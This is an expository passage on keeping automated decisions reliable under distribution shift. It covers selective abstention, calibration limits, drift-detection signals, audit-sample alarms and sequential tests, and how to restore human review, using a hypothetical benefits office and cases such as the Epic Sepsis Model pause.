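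Covariate shift, a change in the mix of files, can produce either failure. Suppose that self-employed delivery riders, once rare among claimants, come to make up a quarter of the office's 10,000 daily claims. If the system gives riders' claims the same confidence scores as everyone else's, it decides 1,750 of their 2,500 claims without a caseworker. An error rate of 13% on those is enough to bring the day's total errors to 280. If it gives riders low scores and defers 90% of their claims, the total deferred reaches 4,500. Most riders then wait for a caseworker, while most other tenants get an answer at once.

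Confidence scores can be as misleading when evidence is missing as when new kinds of claimant appear. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering (2026)* finds that a threshold can predictably control how many questions a model answers, yet no longer reflect real uncertainty when part of the evidence disappears. A benefits office would face the same problem if a faulty scanner dropped the second page of every tenancy agreement and the scores stayed high.

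### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a very common type of neural network becomes more confident about a claim unlike any in its training data, though one might expect it to become less confident.

The units of a ReLU network pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. This divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the raw output for each answer is a linear formula. If all the figures in a file grow in proportion, the file eventually enters a region and stays there. The gap between the highest raw output and the others then keeps growing, and the standard conversion into probabilities turns a large gap into a confidence close to 1. Under a mild condition on the network, this happens in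 almost every direction in which the figures can grow.

Suppose, as a simplification, that the log-odds of refusing a claim rise by 3 for every €1,000 of monthly rent. A rent of €1,000 gives a confidence of 0.95. A rent of €3,000 gives log-odds of 9 and a confidence of 0.9999, even if no rent in the training data exceeded €1,500. Temperature scaling with a *T* of 2 would reduce the log-odds to 4.5, but the confidence would still be 0.989, well above the threshold. With any fixed *T*, a high enough rent would still push the confidence above the threshold.

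The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues point out that it therefore doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a maximum, and most fields in a benefit claim have natural limits too. The proof does establish that nothing in the design of these networks forces confidence down on unfamiliar cases, but only tests can show whether real claims get confident wrong answers.

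Fixing overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs requires changing the model or how it learns. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give equal probabilities to every answer on images of noise, which also reduced confidence on unrelated real images without harming accuracy on the original task. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks (2023)* adds a class whose probability comes to dominate the others far from the training data. A benefits office would need an explicit rule to send claims assigned to this class to a human reviewer, as it would for claims that receive the answer "I don't know".

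In an early large experiment, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) found overconfidence on less extreme inputs. They distorted photographs in 16 ways at five strengths. Temperature scaling, fitted on undistorted images, worked well under mild distortion, but calibration error rose considerably as the distortion grew. Ensembles, which average the answers of several separately trained networks, performed best under strong distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit. In a simpler test, they showed images of other things to models trained to recognise handwritten digits, and most methods still gave high-confidence answers. *Trust Issues* (2020) found that uncertainty estimates also didn't reliably identify unfamiliar cases in medical tables, which are closer than photographs to benefit records.

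### Why rescaling does not restore the order

When scores stop matching results, the office can recalibrate them. Recalibrating on old claims does not help if the scores still match the results for those claims. New claims with known answers would help the office correct the average score, but the usual methods would still leave the claims in the same order.

The order of the scores may be the real problem. Suppose the system gives an ordinary claim a score of 0.96 and has a 95% chance of deciding it correctly, but gives a rider's claim a score of 0.98 and has only an 80% chance. A correction that preserves the order of the scores still ranks the rider's claim higher. Any threshold strict enough to defer the rider's claim also defers the ordinary one, so when the office raises the threshold to reduce errors, it also sends caseworkers many claims that the system would have decided correctly.

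*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures the gap between a system's accuracy on the cases it accepts and the best accuracy possible at the same automation rate. An ideal system would accept every correct decision before any wrong one. If *a* is the system's accuracy on all cases and *c* its automation rate, the best possible accuracy on the accepted cases is therefore 1 when *c* ≤ *a*, and *a*/*c* when *c* is larger.

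The benefits office's system is right on 93.3% of all claims, so if its confidence scores ranked every correct decision above every wrong one, it could decide 70% of claims without any errors. It actually gets 1% of those claims wrong, a gap of one percentage point. In the silent failure the gap grows to four points, provided the system is still right on at least 70% of all claims.

Some of the gap comes from ambiguous cases, where even the best possible model would make mistakes. The rest can come from a model that is too simple, scores that put cases in the wrong order, too little test data, imperfect training and distribution shift. Rabanser and Papernot tested the effect of shift on three kinds of data:

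- They trained models on artificial points arranged in two interlocking crescents, then slanted, rotated or moved the test points.
- They used CIFAR-10C, a set of small photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise, at five levels of severity.
- They used Camelyon17-WILDS, a cancer-detection dataset in which the test images come from a different hospital system than the training images.

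As the shift became more severe, accuracy at each automation rate fell further below the ideal because abstention became worse at separating the cases the model got right from those it got wrong. The difficulty of classifying blurred photographs doesn't fully explain the gap, since the ideal already accounts for the model's lower overall accuracy.

In a separate experiment on unshifted photographs from 100 categories, ensembles of five networks narrowed the gap most, and self-adaptive training, which revises doubtful labels while the model learns, narrowed it slightly. Temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged. Rabanser and Papernot found a similar pattern when they tested a small language model on exam questions. With three or more possible answers, temperature scaling can swap two cases in the confidence ranking, but they show that this has little effect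 overall.

They didn't compare these methods on changed inputs, for which they recommend other measures, including giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones, training further on new data, and using methods that detect the change. The 2019 experiment with distorted photographs is better evidence that ensembles help when inputs change, though even ensembles became less accurate and less well calibrated as the distortion grew.

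### Comparing a case with past successes and mistakes

To put claims in a better order, an office needs information that the confidence score leaves out. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, get it from the model's own record. Their method starts from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on how best to choose between two hypotheses, which here are that the model is right about a case and that it is wrong. For any share of correct answers that an office is willing to defer, the rule that lets through the fewest errors accepts a case when the ratio

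*s*(*x*) = *p*_c(*x*) / *p*_w(*x*)

is high enough. Here *p*_c(*x*) is the density of cases like *x* among those that the model gets right, and *p*_w(*x*) is the density among those that it gets wrong.

Nobody knows these densities exactly, so Heng and Soh estimate the ratio from distances. They run the model on training cases with known answers and sort the cases into successes and mistakes. For a new case, they use the model's internal representation to compare its distance to the nearest successes with its distance to the nearest mistakes, usually averaging over 25 to 50 neighbours in each group. If a rider's claim is twice as far from past successes as from past mistakes, it gets a low score even when the model's confidence is 0.98. A second version summarises each group with bell-shaped distributions instead of looking up neighbours. Both versions worked best when combined with a score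 based on the model's raw outputs.

The tests used ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, and six variants that include sketches, artistic renditions and corrupted images. Each test on a variant mixed changed images with original ones. On a scale where 0 is a perfect order and 1 is no better than random, the ordinary confidence score averaged 0.387 with one image model, and the best combination averaged 0.163. Much of that improvement didn't depend on the record of successes and mistakes, since the difference between the model's two highest raw outputs scored 0.200 by itself. The combination also did much better on the original photographs, so its advantage isn't specific to shift. On Amazon product reviews, the improvement under shift was small, from 0.401 to 0.387.

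The method assumes that the possible answers stay the same and that there are enough labelled successes and mistakes. The neighbour version is optimal only as the number of cases grows without limit, and the other version is optimal only if the internal representations follow bell-shaped distributions. An estimate from old cases must also still describe where the model goes wrong. After the income limit falls, December's claims from tenants earning €1,450 are still labelled as successes, so January's claims from similar tenants would get high scores even though paying them is now wrong.

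Even when all the assumptions hold, the lemma guarantees only the best order. It puts no limit on the error rate after a shift, so an office can't use Heng and Soh's method to work out which threshold would give a 1% error rate.

### A certified threshold on changed tasks

SHIFT-JEV tries to provide that limit. It estimates each answer's risk of being wrong from several signals, including the highest probability, the margin over the next answer and the number of options. It divides a set of cases with known answers into two halves and uses the first to fit the risk score and propose thresholds. It then tests those thresholds on the second half, from strictest to most permissive. A threshold passes if the upper confidence bound on its error rate is below the target. The method stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed. If none passes, the model abstains on every case.

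Saeed and colleagues trained two sizes of language model on four familiar tasks and tested them in nine changed environments. With three training runs each, this gave 27 tests per model. The target was an error rate of at most 10% among the answers given.

| Method | Smaller model: cases answered | Errors among answers | Tests above 10% errors | Larger model: cases answered | Errors among answers | Tests above 10% errors |
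|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, certified threshold | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 |
| Learned risk score, certified threshold | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 |
| Full SHIFT-JEV | 33.3% | 5.2% | 4 | 60.1% | 6.2% | 6 |
| Conformal sets | 53.6% | 24.5% | 14 | 73.8% | 12.1% | 9 |

The averages don't show failures in individual environments. Even the full method exceeded the target in four to six tests. Its extra feature, which applies a stricter threshold to cases that look unfamiliar, made little difference. Applying the stricter threshold to every case cut the failures to three for the smaller model and two for the larger one, but the larger model then answered only 52.7% of cases. The researchers found this rule after looking at the results, so it needs a new test.

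The learned risk score's advantage over the highest probability seems to come from taking the number of possible answers into account. The two scores put cases in nearly the same order, so a better order can't explain the advantage. A given probability means something different when there are four possible answers than when there are 77. An office that uses one threshold for several kinds of decision could have the same problem.

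Both kinds of failure appeared in the tests. MMLU, a collection of exam questions, resembles some of the familiar tasks. With the learned risk score, the larger model answered 66.5% of these questions and got 16.0% of its answers wrong. On Banking77, where a model sorts bank customers' messages into 77 types, neither model answered anything, so a bank would have had to handle every message by hand. Abstaining was still sensible, because even the smaller model's most confident 5% of decisions were wrong at least 30% of the time.

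The models also did poorly when the researchers removed the correct answer from the list. Every remaining choice was wrong, yet the full method abstained on only about 40% of cases on average. The same problem could arise if a benefits office began transferring some claims to another agency while its software could still only pay or refuse them.

The certificate was nearly useless at the stricter error limit of 5%. Full SHIFT-JEV answered none of the changed cases with the smaller model and 1.4% with the larger one, so it rarely exceeded the limit. The calibration sets were too small to certify a 5% error rate unless the observed rate was about 2% or 3%.

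A certified threshold is guaranteed to meet its target with a probability of at least 90% if new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. This guarantee applies separately to each known kind of case and doesn't extend to new kinds, so the results in the table are only measurements and may not carry over to another shift. The models were much smaller than today's leading ones. Larger models may make fewer errors, but the guarantee would still depend on the same assumption.

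### What a guarantee has to assume

According to *Learning When to Stop (2026)*, a method can be guaranteed to work under any shift in inputs only if it assumes something about the structure of the problem or lets the system abstain on some cases. But abstention is of little use to an office if the system must defer almost every case to keep its error rate low.

*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies certificates that guarantee both a maximum error rate and a minimum automation rate. It assumes covariate shift, meaning that the mix of files changes but the correct answer for any given file does not. It also assumes a known limit on how much more common any kind of file can become. The method estimates the error rate from old claims with known answers, giving more weight to the kinds that have become more common. If riders' claims rose from 2.5% to 25% of the intake,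 each old riders' claim would count ten times. New claims are enough to estimate the automation rate, even without known answers.

This takes many more labelled claims when the office asks for nearly the best possible combination of error rate and automation. In simulations, halving the remaining margin roughly quadrupled the number needed. If the office knows only the limit on the shift and not the weights, no procedure can provide a reliable certificate for every shift within that limit, however much data the office collects. Further assumptions can make such a certificate possible, for example that claims fall into fixed groups whose internal mix doesn't change.

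Even then, across 1,024 simulated settings, the procedure issued only eight certificates when it had to estimate the weights, compared with 583 when it had the exact weights. None of the certificates was wrong in either case. In a test on real data, Liu and colleagues moved a question-answering system from one collection of texts to another, and the procedure did not certify it.

An office can avoid making assumptions about how claims have changed by checking the answers in recent cases. *Drift-to-Action Controllers (2026)* computes an upper bound on the automated error rate from a random sample of these newly checked cases. The bound can reflect even a new income limit, as long as the people checking the answers apply the new rule. It covers only the sampled period, so the checking has to continue. With 300 checks a day, the benefits office would find about 12 errors a day during the silent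 failure, compared with three on an ordinary day.

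## Detecting a change and triggering human review

Auditing a sample of decisions would soon reveal the silent failure, but it takes up caseworkers' time. The benefits office can also watch figures that take less work to collect, such as the number of claims in the queue. To act on any of these measures, the office needs triggers, which are rules set in advance that increase human review or stop the system when a figure crosses a limit.

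### Seven signals and their blind spots

| Signal | Can reveal | Misses | Usual delay | Common false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of files | Covariate shift, faulty scanners | Concept shift when files look the same | Hours to days | Seasonal changes in who applies |
| Confidence scores | Shifts that lower confidence | Confident errors, most label shift | Hours to days | Software updates, hard claims decided correctly |
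| Deferral rate | Visible failures | Silent failures | A day or two | Mondays, month-ends, a new threshold |
| Disagreement between models | Unfamiliar kinds of claim | Errors that the models share | Hours to days | Retraining one of the models |
| Caseworkers' overrides | Any shift that affects deferred claims | Errors above the threshold | Days | New staff or new guidance |
| Complaints and appeals | Errors that hurt claimants | Overpayments, errors nobody notices | Weeks to months | Press coverage, clearer letters |
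| Errors in audit samples | Any shift that raises the error rate | Rare errors, small groups | Days | Chance, checkers' mistakes |

Inputs are available as soon as a claim arrives. Banks often monitor them with the population stability index, which compares the old share *o* of each kind of case with its new share *n*:

PSI = Σ (*n* − *o*) · ln(*n*/*o*)

If delivery riders went from 2.5% of claims to 25%, the index would be about 0.58. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) gives 0.2 as the usual limit and points out that such rules of thumb have no theoretical basis or known error rates. A rise from 2.5% to 10% gives an index of only 0.11, so riders' share of claims could quadruple without triggering an alarm.

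Small changes in inputs only show up in large batches. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested several detectors on 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group. With batches of 4,000 images, their most sensitive method flagged a 40% increase in male patients. With batches of 500, it flagged no increase of any size they tried. The method could detect a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but needed a 30% increase in those over 65, and the researchers could not explain why. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports the same trade-off for overhead images of land. Larger batches reveal more shifts but take longer to fill and process.

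Some monitoring tools use confidence scores to estimate accuracy. In the silent failure, such a tool would still estimate 70 errors a day when there are actually 280, because the scores have not changed. Solozobov notes that these estimates typically overstate performance after a concept shift.

The deferral rate is easy to track because the office already counts its queue. If claims were independent, the daily number of deferrals would differ from its usual 3,000 by more than 140 on only about one day in 370 by chance. Actual daily counts vary more than that, so it makes sense to compare a Monday with other Mondays.

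Two models can give different answers only where they have learned different rules. If both learned from December's claims, both will wrongly approve payment to the tenant who earns €1,450 in January.

Caseworkers, by contrast, may know about the new income limit, so their overrides can reveal a concept shift, but only on claims they see. On an ordinary day they should reverse about 600 of the system's suggestions on deferred claims. A rise to 750 would be worth investigating, and so would a fall to 400, which could mean that tired staff have stopped checking. At one large American health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the alerts from a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* attributes this figure to fatigue and workload as much as to the program's failures. A manager therefore can't assume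 that an ignored alert was wrong.

### Harmless shifts and late answers

Inputs can change without the system making more errors, so a change alone is not a reason to restore human review. When students apply for rent support in September, the mix of files changes sharply, but if most students have one employer and one payslip, the error rate may even fall. Similarly, when COVID-19 reached the Canadian hospitals, Kore and colleagues found that their detector flagged the change in the X-rays, with some delay, while the overall performance of the software that read them stayed about the same. However, that performance was averaged across 14 diagnoses, and in other tests the results for single diagnoses changed more than the average.

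Comparing decisions with the correct answers would show whether a shift is harmful, but those answers often arrive late. Bank customers may take days or weeks to report a fraudulent payment, and some medical predictions can't be checked for years. An overpaid benefit may go unnoticed until a yearly review. If errors took 60 working days to surface, the office's silent failure would produce 12,600 extra wrong decisions in the meantime.

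*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates delays in obtaining correct answers for a mental health classifier. An alarm was set to go off when precision, the share of positive predictions that are right, fell by more than 5%. When correct answers were available at once, the alarm went off soon after the decline began. Later answers delayed the alarm, and with the longest delays it never went off during the simulation. Monitoring 22 input features did not reveal the decline.

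Solozobov tested indicators that don't require correct answers on about 590,000 card transactions, with artificial shifts and simulated delays of 30 to 180 days. The indicators detected all covariate and mixed shifts. They never detected a concept shift that left the inputs unchanged, which no method can detect without correct answers.

An audit sample avoids most of the delay when a person can work out the right answer from the file, as with a rent claim. This doesn't work for a loan, because nobody can check today whether the borrower will repay.

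### An alarm built on audit samples

Suppose the benefits office uses 100 of its 300 spare reviews for a permanent alarm and keeps the rest for small groups and busy days. Each day caseworkers check 100 automatic decisions picked at random, and the alarm goes off if they find eight or more errors in three days. If *p* is the true error rate, the chance of an alarm in a three-day period follows from the binomial distribution:

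*P*(alarm) = 1 − Σ C(300, *k*) · *p*ᵏ · (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* = 0 to 7

| True error rate | Expected errors in 300 checks | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 1% |
| 2% | 6 | 25% |
| 3% | 9 | 68% |
| 4% | 12 | 91% |

The alarm suits the silent failure, in which the error rate rises to 4%. By the end of the three days, the system will have made 840 wrong decisions, 630 more than usual. The alarm is much less useful if the rate only doubles, to 2%. A limit of six errors would detect that increase in 56% of periods, but it would also trigger the alarm in 8% of periods when nothing was wrong.

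The office should count only confirmed errors. If it counted every decision that caseworkers dispute, the caseworkers' own mistakes would set off the alarm in about nine periods out of ten, even at an error rate of 1%.

A serious problem in a small group can also go undetected. If self-employed tenants receive 350 of the 7,000 automatic decisions and their error rate rises from 1% to 20%, the overall rate increases to only about 2%, and three periods in four will pass without an alarm.

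### Why repeated looks raise false alarms

A year of 250 working days contains 83 separate three-day periods. If each period has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one during the year is 62%. If the office instead checks the past three days every evening, it should expect roughly two false alarms a year rather than one.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, use simulated yes-or-no results to demonstrate the problem with repeated checks. They computed an ordinary lower confidence bound that should be wrong 10% of the time. It was wrong 10% of the time when they checked only once, at a sample size chosen beforehand. When they recomputed it as results accumulated, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%, because each check is another chance to get a misleading result.

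One remedy is to divide the permitted 10% among the looks, for example 5% for the first and 2.5% for the second. With this division, the allowance shrinks so fast that the bound stops getting tighter as data accumulate, and the test may miss a real decline.

A sequential test is valid however often anyone looks. One way to construct it is as a bet against the assumption that nothing is wrong. The office starts with an imaginary €1. Every checked decision that proves wrong multiplies the money by 4, and every correct one multiplies it by 0.96/0.99, or about 0.97. Each factor is the probability of that result at an error rate of 4%, divided by its probability at 1%. If the rate really is 1%, the bet is fair, because the average factor is

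0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × (0.96/0.99) = 1

If the bets are fair, the chance that the money ever reaches €100 is at most 1% (Ville's inequality), even if the office looks at the total after every claim and never stops. If the error rate is 4% from the start, the money reaches €100 after about 200 checks on average, which takes two days.

A bet has to suit the change it is meant to detect. At an error rate of 2%, this bet slowly loses money and would probably never raise an alarm, so practical methods split the money across several bets or adjust the bets over time. Even then, mild deterioration takes longer to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that, for its method, the expected delay is inversely related to how much the shift increases errors.

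Quiet periods also delay detection. After ten days at a 1% error rate, the €1 will typically have shrunk to less than a ten-millionth of a euro. If the rate then rises to 4%, it will take about eight days for the money to reach €100. Monitoring methods solve this by starting a new bet at every case. One version, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, adds up all these bets and raises an alarm when the total reaches a limit. False alarms will eventually happen, but the office can control how often. With a limit of 25,000, on average at least 25,000 checks will pass before a false alarm, which is a working year at 100 checks a day.

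### Alarms for harmful shifts only

Podkopaev and Ramdas wanted an alarm that harmless shifts would not set off, so they test the error rate instead of the inputs. The office would start from its error rate in normal conditions. If it found 30 errors in 3,000 checks, the upper bound on that rate would be 1.4%. It would then decide how much deterioration to tolerate, say one percentage point. As new checks come in, it would compute a lower bound on the current error rate that remains valid however often it looks. The alarm goes off when this lower bound passes 2.4%. The method still works if the correct answers arrive late or in batches, but the alarm will then be late too.

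In one experiment, researchers distorted images of handwritten digits and set the tolerance at ten points. Only moving the digits within the image consistently set off the alarm, though this arguably looks like the mildest distortion to a human. An engineer judging by eye would probably have worried more about a different distortion.

The form of the test that allows for gradual change tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so it can be slow to detect a rise. If the office had 100 days at 1% and the rate then rose to 4%, the average would take another 88 days to pass 2.4%. To avoid this delay, the office would have to restart the test regularly or use the version that begins a new test at every case.

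Conformal test martingales apply the betting idea to the strangeness scores of conformal prediction. For each new claim, the office calculates the share of earlier claims that were stranger. If nothing has changed, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. After a harmful change, strange claims become common and the shares cluster near 0. A simple bet on this clustering multiplies the money by 1.5 minus the share, so a share of 0.02 gives a factor of 1.48 and a share of 0.9 gives 0.6. The average factor is 1 if nothing has changed, so an alarm set at €100 again has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely. The strangeness score normally depends on the correct answer, so the office still needs checked claims.

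An ordinary conformal martingale can raise an alarm over any change, including a harmless one. To try to prevent this, *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) runs two martingales, a main test and an input test that uses only inputs. When the input test detects a new mix of cases, the main test gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones and raises an alarm only if the results still look strange. Comparing the two tests also helps to explain an alarm. If only the main test goes off, the likely cause is a concept shift. If both go off, the mix of cases has probably changed too much for the weighting to correct.

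Prinster and colleagues created a harmless shift in medical spending data after the 500th of 3,000 test cases. The model's prediction ranges contained the right answer more often after the shift, yet the ordinary martingale raised an alarm, while WATCH did not. In an image test, WATCH raised no alarm for mild changes in brightness but raised one when 70% of the images had the strongest change.

They also measured how many cases each method needed to detect a harmful concept shift, averaged over 200 runs:

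| Data | WATCH, single bet | Podkopaev and Ramdas, single test | WATCH, new bet at every case | Podkopaev and Ramdas, new test at every case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

With a single bet or test and a 1% limit on false alarms, WATCH detected changes more than three times as fast as the older method. Most of that advantage disappears when both methods restart at every case, which is probably how an office would use them, and on the bicycle data they tie. However, the older method needs far more computation when it restarts. Ordinary conformal martingales were about as fast as WATCH, so the weighting reduces unnecessary alarms without speeding up the necessary ones.

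### Monitoring with few correct answers

Some organisations can check only a few cases, or none. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitoring method for this situation, called D3M. The last layer of the model is probabilistic, so the monitor can draw many slightly different sets of answers from it. Before the model goes into use, the monitor records, for each of many batches of familiar cases, the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the model's main answers. It later repeats the calculation on new cases and raises an alarm if the result is higher than, say, 95% of the recorded rates.

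The researchers first tested D3M on three shifts known to harm accuracy, allowing a false alarm rate of 10%. With batches of 10, 20 and 50 cases, D3M detected the shift in tissue images from a new hospital 89%, 93% and 99% of the time. On heart disease records, it detected the shift only 38%, 25% and 69% of the time, and the results varied widely between runs.

The researchers then used hospital records to predict whether patients would die within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 performed about as well in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. Another model, trained only on adults aged 18 to 52, performed worse as they added patients of other ages. D3M detected the change, but so did the methods they compared it with. The hospital results are therefore better evidence that D3M avoids needless alarms than that it finds harmful shifts other methods miss.

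D3M's 5% limit on false alarms applies to each batch, so an office that tested one batch every working day would get about 12 false alarms a year. The method's guarantees also depend on assumptions about the shift. Because D3M uses only inputs, it cannot detect that parliament has lowered the income limit.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few human answers with many from a second model. Suppose a second model checks the office's automatic decisions and flags 4.3% of them as wrong. On the 100 decisions that caseworkers have also checked, the model flags five as wrong, while the caseworkers find two errors. The model has therefore overstated the error rate by three percentage points, and subtracting these gives a corrected estimate of 1.3%. This correction removes the second model's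 bias on average, however poor the model is, but a better model makes the estimate more precise.

The method puts these estimates into Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. In the experiments, each step supplied one case with a true answer and 15 without. As the researchers added noise to photographs, the average error passed the permitted limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the original test, which used only the true answers, raised one at about step 800. A method that used no true answers never raised an alarm. In a test on a language model that answers questions, the average error passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the original test at about step 530.

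The saving is 30 or 40 checked cases, less than half a day's work for an office that checks 100 a day. It would matter more to a clinic that gets one confirmed diagnosis a day. Zhang and colleagues also allowed a generous 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and a stricter limit would have delayed detection by both methods.

### How nurses stopped a sepsis alert

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital paused the Epic Sepsis Model, a program widely used in American hospitals to score a patient's risk of developing sepsis in the next six hours from 0 to 100. Michigan alerted staff at a score of 6. The hospital paused the program after nurses reported that alerts had risen to a level that felt untenable, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The hospital's committee for clinical AI made the decision, according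 to a letter to a medical journal by its chair and others (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Both accounts credit the nurses, and neither mentions an automatic alarm.

The pause came three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems:

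| Week, counted from the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week before | 10,189 | 894 | 9% |
| First | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Second | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Third | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Fourth | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |

The share of patients with an alert rose before the number of alerts did, because the hospitals were emptying. The share had stayed at 9% or 10% for the previous eight weeks, so a trigger at 12% would have gone off in the third week. This threshold is chosen in hindsight, and the figures combine 24 hospitals, but the result suggests that a simple trigger could have given the committee some extra days.

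It is less clear whether the model's accuracy had fallen. Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts spurious and explain that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and they note that hospitals had cancelled routine operations, which left a sicker group of patients. Pausing the alerts could be reasonable in either case, because nurses can respond to only a limited number.

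Nurses noticed a flood of alerts within weeks, but missed cases are harder to notice. A separate evaluation of the same model across 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that hospitals had used the model without recognising its poor accuracy, because clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge accuracy across a population.

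### From an alarm to a rule

An alarm is of little use if nobody has decided how to respond to it. The benefits office could adopt a rule that if caseworkers confirm eight or more errors in three days, the manager on duty sends all claims of the affected kind for human review that same day.

Signals that take less work to collect, such as the stability index and deferrals, can trigger extra checks instead of a change in who decides. Kore and colleagues recommend using input monitoring this way where correct answers are expensive to obtain. If the stability index passes its limit or deferrals jump, the office could raise its audit from 100 decisions a day to 300. It would then complete the 300 checks required for the alarm in one day instead of three, and if the shift proved harmless, it would have done only 200 extra checks.

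Some changes are announced, so no statistical signal is needed to detect them. A new income limit, a redesigned form or a replacement scanner can trigger a review on the day it takes effect. Finlayson and colleagues' *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly got worse when the hospital switched record-keeping software, because the new program stored the same measurements slightly differently. People who plan such changes should be required to tell whoever oversees the model.

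The scope of the response depends on the cause. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) argues that engineers need to know where a shift comes from and how much it affects performance before they can decide what to repair. If six of the eight errors concern delivery riders, the office should start by sending riders' claims to human reviewers. Eight errors are too few to prove that other claims are unaffected, so it has to keep auditing those. If the errors have nothing obvious in common, the office may have to stop all automatic decisions, and in some cases the law will require it to suspend the system anyway.

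Whoever is on duty should be able to increase review without waiting for a meeting, because a few days of unnecessary checking usually do less harm than a few days of wrong refusals. A committee can decide later whether to reduce it. Staff also need an easy way to report problems that no trigger covers. Finlayson and colleagues advise telling people who report a concern that it has been noted and what, if anything, has been done about it. Staff who never hear back will probably report less.

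The condition for reducing review should be stricter than the one for increasing it. Suppose the true error rate has settled at 2%, and the office restores automation after any three-day period with fewer than eight errors. The alarm would go off after about 12 working days on average, the office would restore automation within about four more, and this cycle would repeat about 16 times a year.

The office could instead require 3,000 checked claims with no more than 33 errors, which puts the upper confidence bound on the error rate below 1.5%. A system with a 2% error rate would almost never pass. One that had returned to 1% would still fail about one time in four, so the office should decide beforehand when it may retest a system that fails.

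The system no longer decides the claims in question, so the office can return them to shadow running to get decisions to check. The 3,000 claims should all be of the kind that caused the alarm and date from after the repair.

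## Bringing people back into the decisions

Suppose the benefits office's alarm goes off, and six of the eight errors that triggered it concern delivery riders. The manager on duty has to choose which claims go back to human review and what happens to those that must wait. The manager also has to find enough caseworkers, tell them what has changed, and correct the system's earlier mistakes.

### Which claims to send back

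In the silent failure, the system decides 1,750 riders' claims a day without human review and gets 13% of them wrong, while its error rate on everyone else's claims is still 1%. The manager could raise the threshold for everyone, send all riders' claims to caseworkers, or send every claim to caseworkers.

| Response | Claims for caseworkers per day | Claims beyond their capacity | Automated errors per day |
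|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3,000 | 0 | 280 |
| Raise the threshold to 0.98 | 4,200 | 900 | 210 |
| Review all riders' claims | 4,750 | 1,450 | 53 |
| Review everything | 10,000 | 6,700 | 0 |

The figure of 210 assumes that the system is wrong about riders just as often when it scores their claims above 0.98. If so, raising the threshold takes about 17 extra reviews for each automated error it prevents. Reviewing all riders' claims takes about eight, and reviewing everything takes 25.

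A higher threshold makes sense when the scores are too high for all claims but still rank them correctly. Reviewing one segment is better when the office knows the cause of the problem and the software can recognise the affected claims, for instance by the employer's name on the payslip. The office needs to define the segment carefully, because a rule that names one delivery company will miss riders who work for its competitor.

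The office can review everything only briefly, because each day would add 6,700 claims to the queue, which is two days' work.

Stopping the service altogether is easier for some organisations than for others. If a taxi company stops for an evening, most of its customers find another way home, and the company has no backlog the next morning. Tenants still need their rent paid during a stop, so their claims pile up. A stop can also be partial. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that in November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless taxis from state freeways, but not from city streets, calling them an "imminent hazard".

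### What happens to a case that waits

A fallback state is what the system does while it waits for a person. The driverless car industry usually calls this a "minimal risk condition". Seven companies answered questions for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on the remote staff who help such cars. Several said that a car that can't reach a remote person in time will typically pull over. The senator's office objects that this assumes the car can get off the road without help.

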